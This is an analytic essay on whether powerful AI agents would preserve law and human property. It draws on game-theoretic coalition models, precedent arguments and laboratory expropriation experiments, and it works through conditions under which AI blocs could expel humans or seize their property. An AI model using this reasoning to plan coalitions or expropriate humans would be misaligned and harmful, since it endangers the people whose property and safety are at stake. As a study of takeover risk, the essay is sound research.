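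The economist Kaushik Basu asked why a visitor to a strange city should pay a taxi driver after a ride when no police are in sight. The driver might start a fight, but he could threaten any passing pedestrian in the same way, and he doesn't. Myerson's *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* models this as a game in which two people find $20 lying on the ground between them. Each can claim the money or walk away. If only one claims it, that person gets $20, but if both claim it, they fight and both lose. Anyone who expects the other to claim the money therefore does best to walk away. After a taxi ride, both people expect the driver to claim the money. When a pedestrian drops $20 near a driver, both expect the pedestrian to claim it. Their shared idea of who owns the money determines who takes it, although neither cares about justice.

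Basu later applied the idea to officials, for whom law is a focal point that helps them coordinate on whom to punish. The two buyers face a similar problem, except that every driver wants to follow the rule of the road once the others do, and a buyer may not want to follow the law even then. In the numerical example above, a buyer whom the rule protects against only 5% of the wrongs it cares about would rather have no law, even if it could predict perfectly what everyone else would do. Publicizing the rule therefore wouldn't be enough to win that buyer's support.

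Myerson recognises a similar limit: a focal point can only help players choose among equilibria that already exist. In one of his games, the players sit in a circle, someone puts a shiny crown on one player's head, and each player then writes down a name. If they all win money when they all write the same name, they may well choose the player with the crown. If instead each player wins money whenever anyone writes that player's name, everyone writes their own and the crown has no effect.

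The game with the $20 is in one respect more hopeful for weaker parties than the boycott model. The driver leaves the pedestrian's money alone, even though no third party would punish him for taking it, because a fight would leave him worse off than walking away. A weaker party therefore doesn't need to be an essential enforcer if it can make a struggle damaging enough and both sides expect it to stand its ground. If a strong agent could take the money without losing anything, it would do so whatever the convention was. The convention may also favour the strong. Myerson notes that the game has equilibria in which everyone gives way to a bully, or in which members of a lower class always leave empty-handed.

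### The objection that game theory explains too much

A theory that can account for equal rights, class systems and lawlessness does not predict which of them will arise. Daryl Levinson makes this objection in *The Inevitability and Indeterminacy of Game-Theoretic Accounts of Legal Order* (2017). He accepts that game-theoretic accounts can show how obedience to law is compatible with broad self-interest, but argues that they are fundamentally limited because they cannot predict or explain "the size and shape of cooperative equilibria", or how real legal systems emerge and evolve. The legal scholar Eric Posner makes a similar complaint in *Richard McAdams' The Expressive Powers of Law*, his review of a later book by McAdams. He remarks that game theory is better at showing that cooperation is consistent with rationality than at showing that rationality entails it.

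The objection is sound, and it matters here because the size of the equilibrium is partly a matter of whom the law protects. The boycott model doesn't imply that powerful AI agents would find a common rule or, if they did, that the rule would either include humans or leave them out.

The models are more informative about what cannot last. When P = 10 and δ = 0.9, two boycotters can't deter a seller who stands to save 7, whatever their beliefs or culture. A rule that offers nothing to an enforcer whose help is essential will fail. These conclusions hold whichever equilibrium the agents reach, but they assume that the agents pursue their own interests.

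### Rules that machines can read

AI agents could supply several of the legal attributes more easily than people do. Every agent could receive the full text of the rule and all past rulings at once, and read them. It could check that its copy matches everyone else's and that nobody has altered it. If all agents ran identical copies of one classifier with fixed settings, they would all give the same description of an act the same label. That is almost exactly what Hadfield and Weingast mean by impersonal reasoning. Hearings would also take little time and effort, so an agent with unusual circumstances could present its evidence before every important decision.

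An open process might still become less necessary. Hadfield and Weingast concede that, with two buyers and one seller, their model could work even if the institution only answered questions and nobody could reproduce its reasoning. They expect this to fail in practice because questions are costly, disclose private information and would overwhelm a single institution. A classifier that each agent can run on its own hardware removes most of these obstacles. AI agents might then settle on a rule whose labels they can all compute but cannot explain. That could be enough for the enforcers, but people outside the system would lose the public reasons they need to understand a ruling or argue against it.

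Neutrality looks harder to achieve than consistency. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer may still favour the developer that trained it, and identical copies would all have the same bias. Stability also requires more than keeping the text of a rule unchanged, because an agent that upgrades itself may then interpret the same words differently. The other agents might not notice until it failed to join in a punishment.

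Agents may interpret a rule differently even if its wording is machine-readable. *Legal Indeterminacy and Institutional Design* (2003) gives two reasons why people who agree on a principle such as "treat people equally" still disagree about specific cases: the complexity of the world and moral diversity. More computing power should help with complexity, but it would help less with moral diversity, since agents with different goals would still disagree about which similarities between cases matter.

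Pi goes further in *The Indeterminacy of Legal Rules* and argues that neither precedents nor statutes can fix the correct outcome of any dispute. If so, any regularity in legal decisions must have causes outside the law, such as economic rationality or social conditioning. People evidently agree on many cases, so the practical question is whether AI agents would share enough of those causes to agree too. Systems with similar training might, but two classifiers from different developers could agree on every past ruling and still disagree about the next case.

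Running the same code would prevent that disagreement, but the agents would also need the same facts. Suppose the rule forbids taking control of another agent's data centre without its consent. One agent's records may contain a valid consent, while another's suggest that someone forged it. The same code would then give the two agents different answers about whether the rule was broken, even though each had applied it correctly to the records it had.

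An agent that wants to break a shared rule can look for a profitable act that some enforcers would call a violation and others would not. Whether enforcers can rely on the rule therefore depends on how much they disagree about the most ambiguous profitable act, rather than the average one. The agents could reduce this danger by requiring anyone with a doubtful plan to get a ruling first, but they would still have to agree on who gives the ruling and which plans are doubtful enough to need one.

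## When a coalition of strong agents can push others out

Even when all enforcers interpret a rule the same way, it can still fail if some of them agree to break it together. For example, three of five equally strong agents could seize the territories of the other two. The two victims could not stop them, but the three might hold back because they fear one another. Once only three agents remain, any two can rob the third, so each has to consider that it could be the next victim.

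*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) presents a mathematical model of how a strong coalition can push others out. It focuses on dictatorships, where no constitution or court protects the members of a ruling group from each other. Powerful AI agents with no common superior would be in much the same position.

### How the model works

Each agent has a fixed strength, and a coalition's strength is the sum of its members' strengths. A coalition is winning if it holds more than a fraction α of the whole group's strength, where α is one half under majority rule. A winning coalition can permanently expel everyone else. Some of the survivors may then expel others, and this continues until the expulsions stop. The agents who remain divide the group's resources. Every agent wants above all to be one of them. Its second preference is for partners who are weak relative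 to itself, because it then gets a larger share of the resources.

Agreements are not binding, so partners cannot credibly promise to spare each other later or to divide the resources in a particular way. Each agent therefore has to work out where a coalition would lead before joining it. In the formal game, a randomly chosen agent proposes a coalition that includes itself. The members of that coalition vote in turn, and if those in favour are strong enough to win, everyone outside the coalition is pushed out. The survivors then repeat the procedure.

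A self-enforcing coalition is a group no part of which is both strong enough and willing to throw out the rest. This sounds circular, because a part will be willing only if it would hold together afterwards. Acemoglu and colleagues avoid the circle by starting with the smallest groups and working up:

1. A single agent is self-enforcing.
2. For a larger group, list every smaller coalition within it that is both winning and self-enforcing.
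3. If there are none, the whole group is self-enforcing and stays together.
4. If there are some, the one with the least total strength expels everyone else.

γ(Y) is the combined strength of coalition Y, and φ(X) is the coalition that ends up ruling when the game starts with group X. Y wins within X if γ(Y) > αγ(X). φ(X) is the coalition with the smallest γ(Y) among the smaller coalitions Y that win within X and satisfy φ(Y) = Y. If no such Y exists, φ(X) = X.

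The last step follows from what the agents want. Any two winning coalitions share at least one member, who prefers the weaker coalition because it gives that member a larger share. The weaker coalition's other members also prefer it, since the stronger one would leave them out. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a final ruling coalition always exists. There is only one if no two coalitions are exactly equal in strength, and it does not depend on who makes the first proposal.

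### Who stays and who goes

In the examples below, majority rule applies and each agent goes by its strength, so "the 5" is the agent with strength 5.

If only two agents are left, the stronger expels the weaker, so no pair is self-enforcing. This keeps three agents with strengths 3, 4 and 5 together. The 3 and the 4 could expel the 5, but the 4 would then expel the 3. The 3 foresees this and refuses to join. The weaker partner in every other pair has the same reason to refuse, and the 5 can't overpower the other two by itself.

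If an agent of strength 10 joins agents of strength 3, 4 and 5, the three weaker agents will expel it. Their combined strength is 12, and they know that they would not go on to expel one another. Two of them could not safely join the 10 to save it, because it would be stronger than both put together and would expel them next.

With strengths of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the weakest agent is expelled instead. The 2, 4 and 7 could beat the 10, but the 7 would then be stronger than the 2 and the 4 together. The 4 and the 7 can safely join the 10, because their combined strength of 11 exceeds its own. Those three form the only self-enforcing majority.

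Another of the paper's examples has five agents, with strengths of 2, 10, 15, 20 and 21. The 2, the 20 and the 21 expel the others. The 2 stays while the 10 and the 15 are pushed out, even though it has only 3% of the group's total strength. The 20 can't trust the 21 without a third party to help it, and the 2 is strong enough to be that third party because the 20 and the 21 differ by only 1. If the 21 grows to 40, however, the 10, 15 and 20 form the ruling coalition instead, so the agent that grew and the 2 both lose their places.

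### When a weak party is worth keeping

Acemoglu and colleagues did not apply their model to humans among powerful AI agents, but we can extend their examples by the same rule. Suppose a weak party with a strength of 0.1 shares a world with the 3, the 4 and the 5. The three strong agents are stable without it, so they expel it. Nor can it form a stable coalition with the 3 and the 4 against the 5, because the 4 would be stronger than the other two combined, at 3.1, and could expel them. The paper proves more generally that adding parties that are weak enough, even several of them, never changes who rules.

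A stronger newcomer sometimes does better. The table shows the result for a fourth agent of any strength, excluding exact ties.

| Strength of the fourth agent | Who remains |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| Between 1 and 5 | The newcomer, 3 and 4 |
| Between 5 and 12 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| Above 12 | The newcomer alone |

Once the newcomer's strength is above 1, it can help the 3 hold back the 4, so the 5 is no longer essential. The 3 and the 4 then prefer the newcomer to the 5, because a weaker partner leaves them with larger shares.

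The paper also gives an example of a group in which every member is needed, with agents of strength 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20. Without the 3, the 20 would face a combined strength of only 19 and could expel everyone else. The 4, the 5 and the 10 therefore refuse to help the 20 expel the 3, even though it is the weakest. The four weaker agents could expel the 20 together, but the 10 won't take part because the 3, 4 and 5 would then expel it.

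This protection depends on strengths that the 3 does not control. If the strongest agent had 18.5, the 4, 5 and 10 could hold it back without the 3, and those three and the strongest agent would expel the 3. At 17.5, the 3 could replace the 4 in that group, and the 4 would be expelled instead. If the strongest agent had more than 22, it could expel everyone. The others need the 3 to hold it back only if its strength is between 19 and 22. This range is 3 wide because a party can tip the balance between two sides only if they differ by less than its own strength. A party with a strength of 0.1 could also be essential, such as among a 3, a 4 and an agent whose strength is between 7 and 7.1. A larger group has more pairs of coalitions that might be nearly equal, but the range in which a party is essential would be just as narrow for each pair.

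Fear of later purges therefore protects only those on whom the balance among the survivors depends, whatever their size. If humans had very little power compared with AI agents, they would have this protection only while strength happened to be distributed among those agents in a way that made the balance depend on humans.

The strong might still leave a weak party alone if expelling it took some effort. In the model, it takes almost none. If agents receive resources in proportion to their strength, removing the agent with strength 0.1 increases each strong agent's share by less than 1%, which would not justify even a small effort. But humans who live on savings, like Hanson's retirees, would own far more than their strength could defend, so expropriating them would bring in much more than in the model.

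### What breaks a stable group

Under majority rule, adding or removing one member always makes a self-enforcing coalition unstable. When a member is added, the old coalition and the newcomer are each self-enforcing, and whichever is stronger can expel the other. The larger group therefore contains a winning, self-enforcing part, so it can't be self-enforcing itself. If removing a member left a self-enforcing group, adding that member back would make the group unstable. But adding the member back restores the original coalition, which was stable.

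A group of AI agents could thus lose its law because one of them fails or is shut down. If the 10 in the group of five fails catastrophically, the 20 can expel the rest. If humans shut down the 20 because they consider it the most dangerous, the 3, 4 and 5 expel the 10. Admitting a new agent can be just as disruptive.

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with the Politburo, the highest ruling body of the Soviet Union. Of the 40 members appointed between 1919 and 1952, 12 survived through 1952, and the Politburo itself decided to execute 17 of the other 28. Acemoglu and colleagues compare Stalin to the agent with strength 20, and Lavrentiy Beria, who took charge of the security ministries after Stalin's death in March 1953, to the agent with strength 10. Beria's colleagues overthrew him within four months and later had him executed. The parallel is suggestive, but nobody measured these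 men's strengths, and Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that rivalry between two groups could also explain an earlier purge, which followed another member's death in 1948.

Insiders are a serious danger to dictators. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, cite an estimate that coups deposed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. They also cite work arguing that many such regimes are a balance between factions that can't defeat one another. Both points fit the model, but also many other theories. A count of coups doesn't show how often plotters held back because they feared becoming the next victims.

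Small changes in strength, unlike changes in membership, usually leave the ruling coalition as it was. In the group of 3, 4 and 5, the strongest agent can grow from 5 to just under 7 without affecting who stays. Above 7, it is stronger than the other two combined and can expel both, so the coalition can collapse suddenly even if the agent grows gradually. If the agents share resources in proportion to strength, the strongest would receive almost half of them at 6.9 and all of them at 7.1.

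When agents are nearly equal in strength, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on are self-enforcing. Each size is twice the previous one plus one. A group of three is stable, and any three agents form a majority in a group of four or five, so they can expel the others. In a group of six, the three strongest can do the same because together they have more than half of the total strength. In a group of seven, three agents are not a majority, and any four, five or six would go on to purge their own members, so all seven stay together.

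Suppose the five agents with territories have strengths of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14. The three weakest expel the two strongest, and they don't fear a further purge because they know the three of them will be stable. With two more agents of similar strength, all seven would be safe. The pattern changes when agents are exactly equal. Two such agents cannot expel each other, so any two of three can safely expel the third.

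### When a bare majority is not enough

Attackers may need much more than half of the total strength, for instance if AI agents can defend data centres more easily than they can seize them. Acemoglu and colleagues show that this can make some agents less safe. Their example is the group of 3, 4 and 5 when α is between 4/7 and 7/12. The other rows in the table apply their rule to higher values.

| Share of strength needed to expel others | Result among 3, 4 and 5 |
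|---|---|
| 50% | All three stay |
| 58% | 3 and 4 expel the 5 |
| 60% | 4 and 5 expel the 3 |
| 65% | 3 and 5 expel the 4 |
| 70% | 4 and 5 expel the 3 |
| 80% | All three stay |

If expelling an agent takes 58% of the total strength, the 3 and the 4 can just expel the 5, because together they hold 58.3%. The 4 then has 57.1% of the pair's strength, which is too little to expel the 3, so the 3 no longer has to fear its partner and has no reason to refuse to join. As defences improve, they protect the conspirators from each other before they protect the victim. In this group, everyone is safe only when expelling an agent takes at least three quarters of the total strength.

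### Where the protection could fail

If expulsion isn't permanent, the weaker agent in a coalition has less to fear from joining a robbery. Suppose the 3 and the 4 rob the 5 but leave it in existence. If the 4 later turns on the 3, the 3 can call the 5 back, and together they have 8 against 4. An AI agent with hidden backups would be difficult to remove for good, which would help it survive but might make others more willing to rob it. Acemoglu and colleagues say that one of the most important challenges for future work is to allow the expelled to influence later decisions.

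The winners in the model also grow no stronger by expelling someone, but AI agents could seize a victim's chips, which are easy to divide. This leaves a serious gap in the protection the 5 seemed to have. If the 3 took three units of the 5's strength and the 4 took two, each would have 6 and neither could expel the other. The 3 would then own half of everything instead of a quarter, and the 4 half instead of a third. They would have to trust each other during the division, but neither would have to rely on the other's promises afterward.

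If agents could make binding promises about shares, different coalitions would form. Theories that allow such promises often predict that the weakest possible winning coalition will rule. Among agents with 2, 4, 7 and 10 units, that coalition is the 2 and the 10, which together hold 12 of the 23 units. The 4 and the 7 would lose their places instead of the 2, which was the only agent to lose its place without binding promises.

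The agents in the model care only about who rules in the end, but an impatient agent might also care about what it gains along the way. Suppose three agents with strengths 3, 4 and 5 receive resources every period in proportion to strength. The 3 gets 1/4 per period if it stays loyal to both partners. If it helps the 4 expel the 5, it gets 3/7 per period until the 4 turns on it, and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of δ, loyalty is worth (1/4)/(1 − δ). If the 4 waits only one period, betraying the 5 is worth 3/7, which is more than loyalty if δ is below 5/12. A more patient agent may also betray a partner if it expects to be safe for long enough. At δ = 0.9, the 3 will betray the 5 if it expects the 4 to wait at least nine periods.

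Two AI agents that cannot share plans or coordinate their defences may also be weaker together than the sum of their strengths. If agents of strength 3 and 4 had a combined strength of only 6, an agent of strength 6.5 could expel them both, although the group of three would be stable if their combined strength were 7.

### How to count copies and blocs

AI agents are harder to count than members of a politburo. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent instance as a model set up for a particular user, with its own history of interactions, memory and tools. Instances of the same model can behave differently or serve different users, so sharing a model does not by itself make them one player in a struggle for power.

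In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law should count AI agents by their goals. They imagine twins, Anna and Betty, whom outsiders cannot tell apart. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. If both are content whenever either gets what she wants, one can take the punishment while the other carries on, so the law must treat them as one agent.

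The same test works for coalitions, because an agent fears being purged only if it cares about its own survival. A copy that wants only a shared goal to succeed loses little if another copy with the same goal takes over its resources. Two such copies would be a stable pair even if they were unequal, which the model otherwise rules out.

Suppose three companies run 3, 4 and 5 AI systems, all of nearly equal strength. If each company's systems act as a bloc, there are three players and nobody is expelled. If every system has its own goals, there are twelve players, and seven of them expel the other five. If the first two companies' systems share a goal, they form a bloc of 7 and can expel the third company's 5. Total strength is the same in all three cases. The third company's systems might believe they were safe because there were three separate blocs, when the other two had already combined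 into a majority.

Experiments give little reason to assume that copies will automatically act together. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of language models play a game in which each chose how many of its 10 points per round to put into a common pool. The pool grew by 60%, and the players split it equally. Some models were told they were playing "another AI agent" and others that they were playing themselves, though the opponent was actually a different model. When both players were instructed to prioritise collective welfare, OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed about 2.3 points less if told it was playing itself. When GPT-4o had selfish instructions and its opponent neutral ones, it contributed about 2.2 points more if told this. After the experimenters reworded the instructions and stopped asking for reasons, most differences shrank to less than a point.

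These results come from 2025 models in a game where players could not be expelled, so they are weak evidence of how today's systems would behave in a struggle for power. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) models coalitions among language-model agents, but those agents choose teammates for a task and do not push out rivals.

Official records may not show the real blocs. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) describes a simulated market with sixteen AI planners and an exact copy of each. Conventional market rules count a copy as a new supplier with its own duties, while a different rule treats a planner and its copies as a lineage that shares one duty. The planners did exactly the same work under both rules. A register of suppliers could therefore list thirty-two names without showing how many sides would form in a conflict. Copying a planner also wouldn't make its side stronger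 if the planner and its copy had to share the same scarce computing power.

Arbel and colleagues propose a type of company, owned by humans and run by AIs, that could make legal identities match AIs' actual goals more closely. An AI manager would risk losing the company's assets if it shared control with AIs that had different goals, so it would have reason to admit only those that shared its own. Other agents could then tell more easily which AIs had the same goals, as long as a legal system protected the companies' property.

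Blocs can also break up as copies accumulate different memories and instructions. Suppose a stable group has members of strength 3, 4 and 5, and the 5 splits into two agents of strength 2.2 and 2.8 with separate goals. These two agents and the 3 now form the weakest self-enforcing majority, and they expel the 4, even though it has not grown stronger or broken any rule.

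## Whether taking from the weak makes the strong less safe

The agents in the coalition model know one another's strength exactly, so each can work out who would be expelled next. The survivors therefore learn nothing new about their own prospects when a very weak party is expelled. Real agents would be less certain, and might have to judge their own safety partly by what the others have already done to someone else. This could protect parties that are too weak to matter in the model.

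### The argument from precedent

In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson answers readers who expect future robots to exterminate humans. Hanson first imagines short people killing all the tall people in one night. Many groups are strong enough to do something like this, but they rarely do. Short people know that the blond might be killed next, "and who knows where it would all end?" Everyone else could also rob or enslave the retired, the sick or the idle rich, but doesn't. Hanson argues that this is partly because such an attack takes a lot of organising, so the victims must own enough to justify the effort, and partly because the first attack makes later ones easier to organise, which leaves the attackers with more to fear.

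Grace set out the reasoning more fully, for a group of agents none of whom is stronger than the rest combined:

1. The law holds because most of the powerful are committed to helping anyone whom others try to rob.
2. An agent that wants to rob a minority must recruit a majority before anyone alerts the rest.
3. Those it approaches risk punishment even for keeping quiet about the plot, so they have good reason to refuse or to report it.
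4. If the plot succeeds anyway, every agent thinks it more likely that others will join the next one, and so has more reason to join it too.
5. Members of the winning side could therefore be the next victims, and those who foresee this won't join the first plot.

The danger of exposure grows with the number of recruits. Suppose each agent that hears of a plot has a 2% chance of reporting it. A plot that needs fifty recruits then has a 36% chance of staying secret, and one that needs three has a 94% chance. Grace accepts that a few very strong agents would find a takeover easier to organise than millions of weaker ones would. If a handful of AI blocs held most of the power, the risk of exposure would do little to protect anyone, and the fear of becoming the next victim would have to be the main deterrent.

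Some agents may be confident that they will always be on the winning side. The argument still holds if these agents are too weak to win by themselves, because they would have to recruit others who fear ending up on the losing side.

Plotters don't need secrecy if they can change the law openly. Guive Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, asks why the rest of the United States doesn't expropriate Alaska, whose wealth outside federal ownership is roughly $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks they hold back partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mainly because expropriation would damage everyone's trust in property. The example is a rather easy test, because each other American would gain only about $3,000, which a little fear, affection or inconvenience could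 outweigh.

Assadi also argues that expropriation harms even people whose property isn't taken, because others stop working and investing, which leaves less to buy. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, requisitioned crops and banned private trade, and the economy collapsed. But because that policy threatened almost every owner in the country, it is weaker evidence about a law that takes everything from one clearly defined group and leaves the rest alone.

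Grace recognised that compassion makes ordinary examples hard to interpret. People may leave pensioners alone because they like them, and AI agents may not like humans. Grace suggested looking instead at people whom most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities, and guessed that even they usually fare much better than they would without law.

### How much fear it takes

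Hanson, Grace and Assadi do not calculate how much fear would deter a robbery. A simple illustration gives some idea. Suppose an agent earns y per year from its property and has a discount factor of δ. Once it has helped to rob a weaker group, it runs a risk h each year of losing everything itself. Its holdings are then worth

y/(1 − δ(1 − h)).

With a yearly income of y = 1 and a discount factor of δ = 0.95, perfectly safe property is worth 20 years' income. A 1% yearly risk of losing it lowers that value to 16.8, a loss of about 3.2 years' income, and a 0.1% risk lowers it by about 0.4. The agent will hold back from taking only if its share of the spoils is worth less than the loss from the added risk. More patient agents have more to lose. At δ = 0.99, safe property is worth 100 years' income, and a 1% risk lowers that by about 50, while a 0.1% risk lowers it by 9.

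If humans own 10% of all property, and AI agents take all of it without losses and divide it in proportion to what each already has, each agent's holdings grow by a ninth. The new property is exposed to the same risk as the old. An agent benefits from the robbery if its proportional gain is greater than δh/(1 − δ), which is 19h at δ = 0.95 and 99h at δ = 0.99.

| Humans' share of all property | Gain in each agent's holdings | Yearly risk that deters at δ = 0.95 | Yearly risk that deters at δ = 0.99 |
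|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 11% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 100% | 5.3% | 1% |
| 90% | 900% | 47% | 9% |

If humans own 1% of everything, an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 will leave them alone as long as it thinks robbing them would give it at least about a one in 1,900 chance of ruin each year. If humans own 90%, that chance would have to be almost one in two. Economic damage can also deter robbery. If humans own 1% and robbing them would permanently lower every agent's income from its property by 1%, the agents would gain nothing.

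The table assumes that the agents start out completely safe. An agent that already runs a risk of 1% has less to protect, so a rise to 2% costs it 2.3 years' income, compared with 3.2 for a rise from zero to 1%. Precedent therefore works best among agents whose property is already secure.

### The hen's eggs and the city of mice

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this argument. They say AIs could consistently respect one another's property while taking ours, just as nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that the farmer is a thief. If they are right, robbing humans leaves h at zero, and even tiny spoils are worth taking.

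Their second example is about how much there is to take. They imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require the human residents to obey the mice, who make decisions by running over a board with the options written on it. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know when or how this arrangement would end, but they are confident that the humans would soon hold almost all the power. They think a world in which AIs did all the work and humans owned most of the wealth would be just as unstable.

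The table supports their point about very unequal ownership. Hanson's retirees live on modest savings, which are much easier to protect than ownership of nine tenths of the world. But humans own practically everything today. They would hold a safe 1% only after AI agents had lawfully acquired the other 99%, and during that transition AI agents would have far more to gain from seizing human property than at the end. A good deal therefore depends on whether AI agents become able to seize human property while humans still own most of the world.

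The analogy with hens is less convincing, because hens have never owned anything under the farmer's law. Taking their eggs therefore doesn't override any title that the neighbours rely on. Humans would start out in the same land registers, share registers and courts as any AI that owned property. An AI that saw another AI strike human owners from a register would have some reason to doubt that its own entry was safe. The analogy would hold if AIs already regarded humans as outside the law, but that is the point in dispute.

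Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger point when they remark that people long failed to respect the property of other cultures, since those victims could certainly own things. They also suggest that AIs might inspect one another's minds, so they would not need to guess from past behaviour who was a thief.

Assadi's counterexample is a man who sells ice cream on a beach. Amazon is vastly better than he is at organising people and using the law, but his property is safe from the company. This shows that a large gap in sophistication doesn't always lead to robbery. However, police and voters who are much like the seller protect him, and humans among AI agents might have no such protectors.

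Both sides could accept the formula, but they disagree about how far h would rise. That depends on whether AI agents would take the robbery of humans as a sign that they could be robbed too.

### What makes a dividing line stand out

A focal point can help a majority choose its victims. Grace argued that if society has one obvious division, an agent that thinks of robbing the other side can expect everyone on its own side to think of the same thing. It may not need to send any messages, and with no plot to report, it has less fear of exposure. If no other division is as clear, the survivors can treat the robbery as a special case. They have little reason to think another attempt would go as smoothly, so they are less afraid of being next.

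Suppose AI agents come in ten equally common kinds. After humans are robbed, the agents put the yearly chance of another robbery at 10%, with each kind equally likely to be the victim. Then h is 1%, and at δ = 0.95 humans are safe if they own up to about 16% of all property. Now suppose the agents consider the line between AIs and humans the only clear one, and put the yearly chance of another robbery at 0.1%. Then h is 0.01%, and humans are safe only if they own less than about 0.2%.

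Grace concluded that humans might be safer among a wide range of different robots, including mixtures of robot and human, since these would make the division between humans and robots less clear. Trade and friendship between the two groups would also help. Giving them different laws or separate legal systems would be a serious mistake.

Hanson gives other reasons for integration. A well-integrated group hears early about a proposal to rob it and can retaliate against those who made the proposal or suggest other victims. Its ruin would also disrupt its dealings with everyone else. He observes that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations or sharply segregated classes. He therefore advises against sending emulated human minds to space or the seas, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property. Some of these protections would weaken as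 AI agents surpassed humans. Humans might not hear about a proposal to rob them if they couldn't follow what the agents told one another, and they would need some strength to threaten retaliation.

Assadi names three narrower rules that AI agents might coordinate on instead of keeping property rights for all. They could recognise only the property of a single superintelligent AI, of every agent with superhuman skill at coordination, or of all AIs. The first would require one AI to overtake everyone else very quickly, which Assadi considers unlikely.

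A cutoff based on skill would be hard to maintain, because skill comes in degrees. If AI agents expropriate everyone below a certain level, the least skilled of those who remain have good reason to fear that the level will rise. Assadi makes the related point that such a cutoff is harder to use when there are many kinds of AI with different levels of skill. Humans would benefit as long as the expropriation needed the support of the less skilled AI agents.

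A line around all AIs has no such slope, which makes it the most dangerous of the three for humans. Assadi replies that most natural divisions never lead to war, and that coalitions of humans and AIs against other humans and AIs are just as possible. Assadi also thinks the line would stand out much more if AIs had no rights. Slaves who revolted sometimes killed free people indiscriminately, because the law had already divided everyone into slave and free. Assadi would therefore let AIs own property, which would also give them something to lose.

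That remedy would remove a legal difference between the groups, but others would remain. For instance, a share register that records whether each owner is human would make it very easy to single out human-owned shares for seizure. This would be harder if humans held their wealth through funds that AI agents also owned, because nobody could seize the human part without first breaking up the fund.

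### Coordinated expropriation in the laboratory

Hugh-Jones and Perroni (2017), in *The logic of costly punishment reversed*, tested whether people use visible differences to choose whom to rob. At two British universities, 712 subjects played in groups of four for twenty rounds. In each round of the main version, everyone received 50 units of experimental money and decided how much to pay into a common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.4 and divided it equally, so the group earned the most if everyone paid in, but each person earned the most by keeping the money.

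Everyone then received another 50 units and could name one other member as a target at no cost. Anyone whom all three other members named lost 50 units. Each of those three gained 15, and the remaining 5 were destroyed.

The threat of expropriation raised average contributions to 26.2 units, compared with 11.7 in groups that had no second stage. The victims were mostly those who had contributed least. Groups that played only the second stage had no record of contributions to guide them, and they carried out 2.7 expropriations on average, compared with 9.6 in groups that played both stages. When nothing singled out a victim, people often failed to expropriate anyone, even though they could have gained by it.

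In further sessions, the experimenters varied how many people it took to rob someone. The robbers shared 45 units no matter how many there were.

| People needed to rob someone | Average contribution | Expropriations per group | Chance that the sole lowest contributor was a victim | Chance for those tied for lowest | Chance for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 55 | 81% | 68% | 65% |
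| 2 | 28 | 16 | 84% | 19% | 12% |
| 3 | 28 | 8 | 70% | 6% | 1% |

When three people had to agree, anyone who had contributed more than the lowest contributor was almost completely safe. When one person could act alone, good conduct offered little protection and contributions fell by half. This supports Grace's view that the law is safer when a robbery needs many participants. An AI bloc that could take humans' property by itself would not need to agree with others on where to draw a line.

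The experimenters also randomly gave each subject a purple or green label, which had no effect on payoffs. In some groups, one person had a different colour from the other three. In the main version, this minority member was a victim about as often overall as each majority member (1.69 versus 1.62 times in twenty rounds). The label mattered only when several people tied for the lowest contribution and the others used it to choose among them.

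Two variations produced stronger effects. In one, the groups played ten rounds with expropriation alone and then ten rounds of the full game, in which the rate of expropriation was 22% for minority members and 2% for the majority. In the other, the experimenters formed new groups after every round, and the rates were 20% and 7%. A third variation, in which people saw inaccurate reports of what others had contributed, produced no significant difference.

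The version with ten rounds of history comes closest to a test of precedent. The danger stayed with the minority, although early robberies could have made everyone feel less safe. Majority members faced a 2% risk per round, compared with 8% in the main version, though the experimenters did not test that difference. Hugh-Jones and Perroni suggest, contrary to the argument from precedent, that people may prefer to target outsiders because a rule of robbing outsiders protects them from being targets themselves.

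The design also helped the majority, because robbing a majority member required all three others, including the minority member. A minority member who had fallen out with the group could therefore keep the others safe by refusing to join in. Humans among much stronger AI agents would have no such veto. This version also had only eleven groups, and a colour label is a much weaker division than the one between humans and machines.

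In the version with a history, majority members who lost their money raised their next contribution by about 12 units, while minority members who lost theirs raised it by only about 2. The minority members may have assumed they would be robbed whatever they did. If the strong rob a group however it behaves, the group has little reason to obey the law, and the strong can then use its disobedience as a pretext for robbing it again.

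Hugh-Jones and Perroni find a similar pattern in gold-rush California, where miners made and enforced their own rules before the state could. A miner who violated someone else's claim risked losing his own. This penalty gave miners a reason to accuse others of violations, and they often accused French, Latin American or Chinese miners. In 1849 a group of Anglo-American miners started working ground that Chileans had worked earlier. When the Chileans returned for the winter, the newcomers held a meeting and took the ground from them by adopting regulations that began "No foreigners shall be permitted to work at these mines."

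A study of twenty-five early mining camps found that ethnically uniform ones were more likely to succeed in enforcing property rights. This could mean that robbing foreigners made everyone's claims less secure, as the argument from precedent predicts, or only that foreigners' claims were insecure. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing whether the Anglo-American miners' own claims became less safe in camps that had driven foreigners out.

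Integration does not always prevent such divisions. Muslims, Serbs and Croats in Bosnia lived in mixed villages and knew one another's customs well. Hugh-Jones and Perroni note that these identities still quickly became a basis for conflict once politicians used the media to demonise the other groups.

### Which lines language models draw

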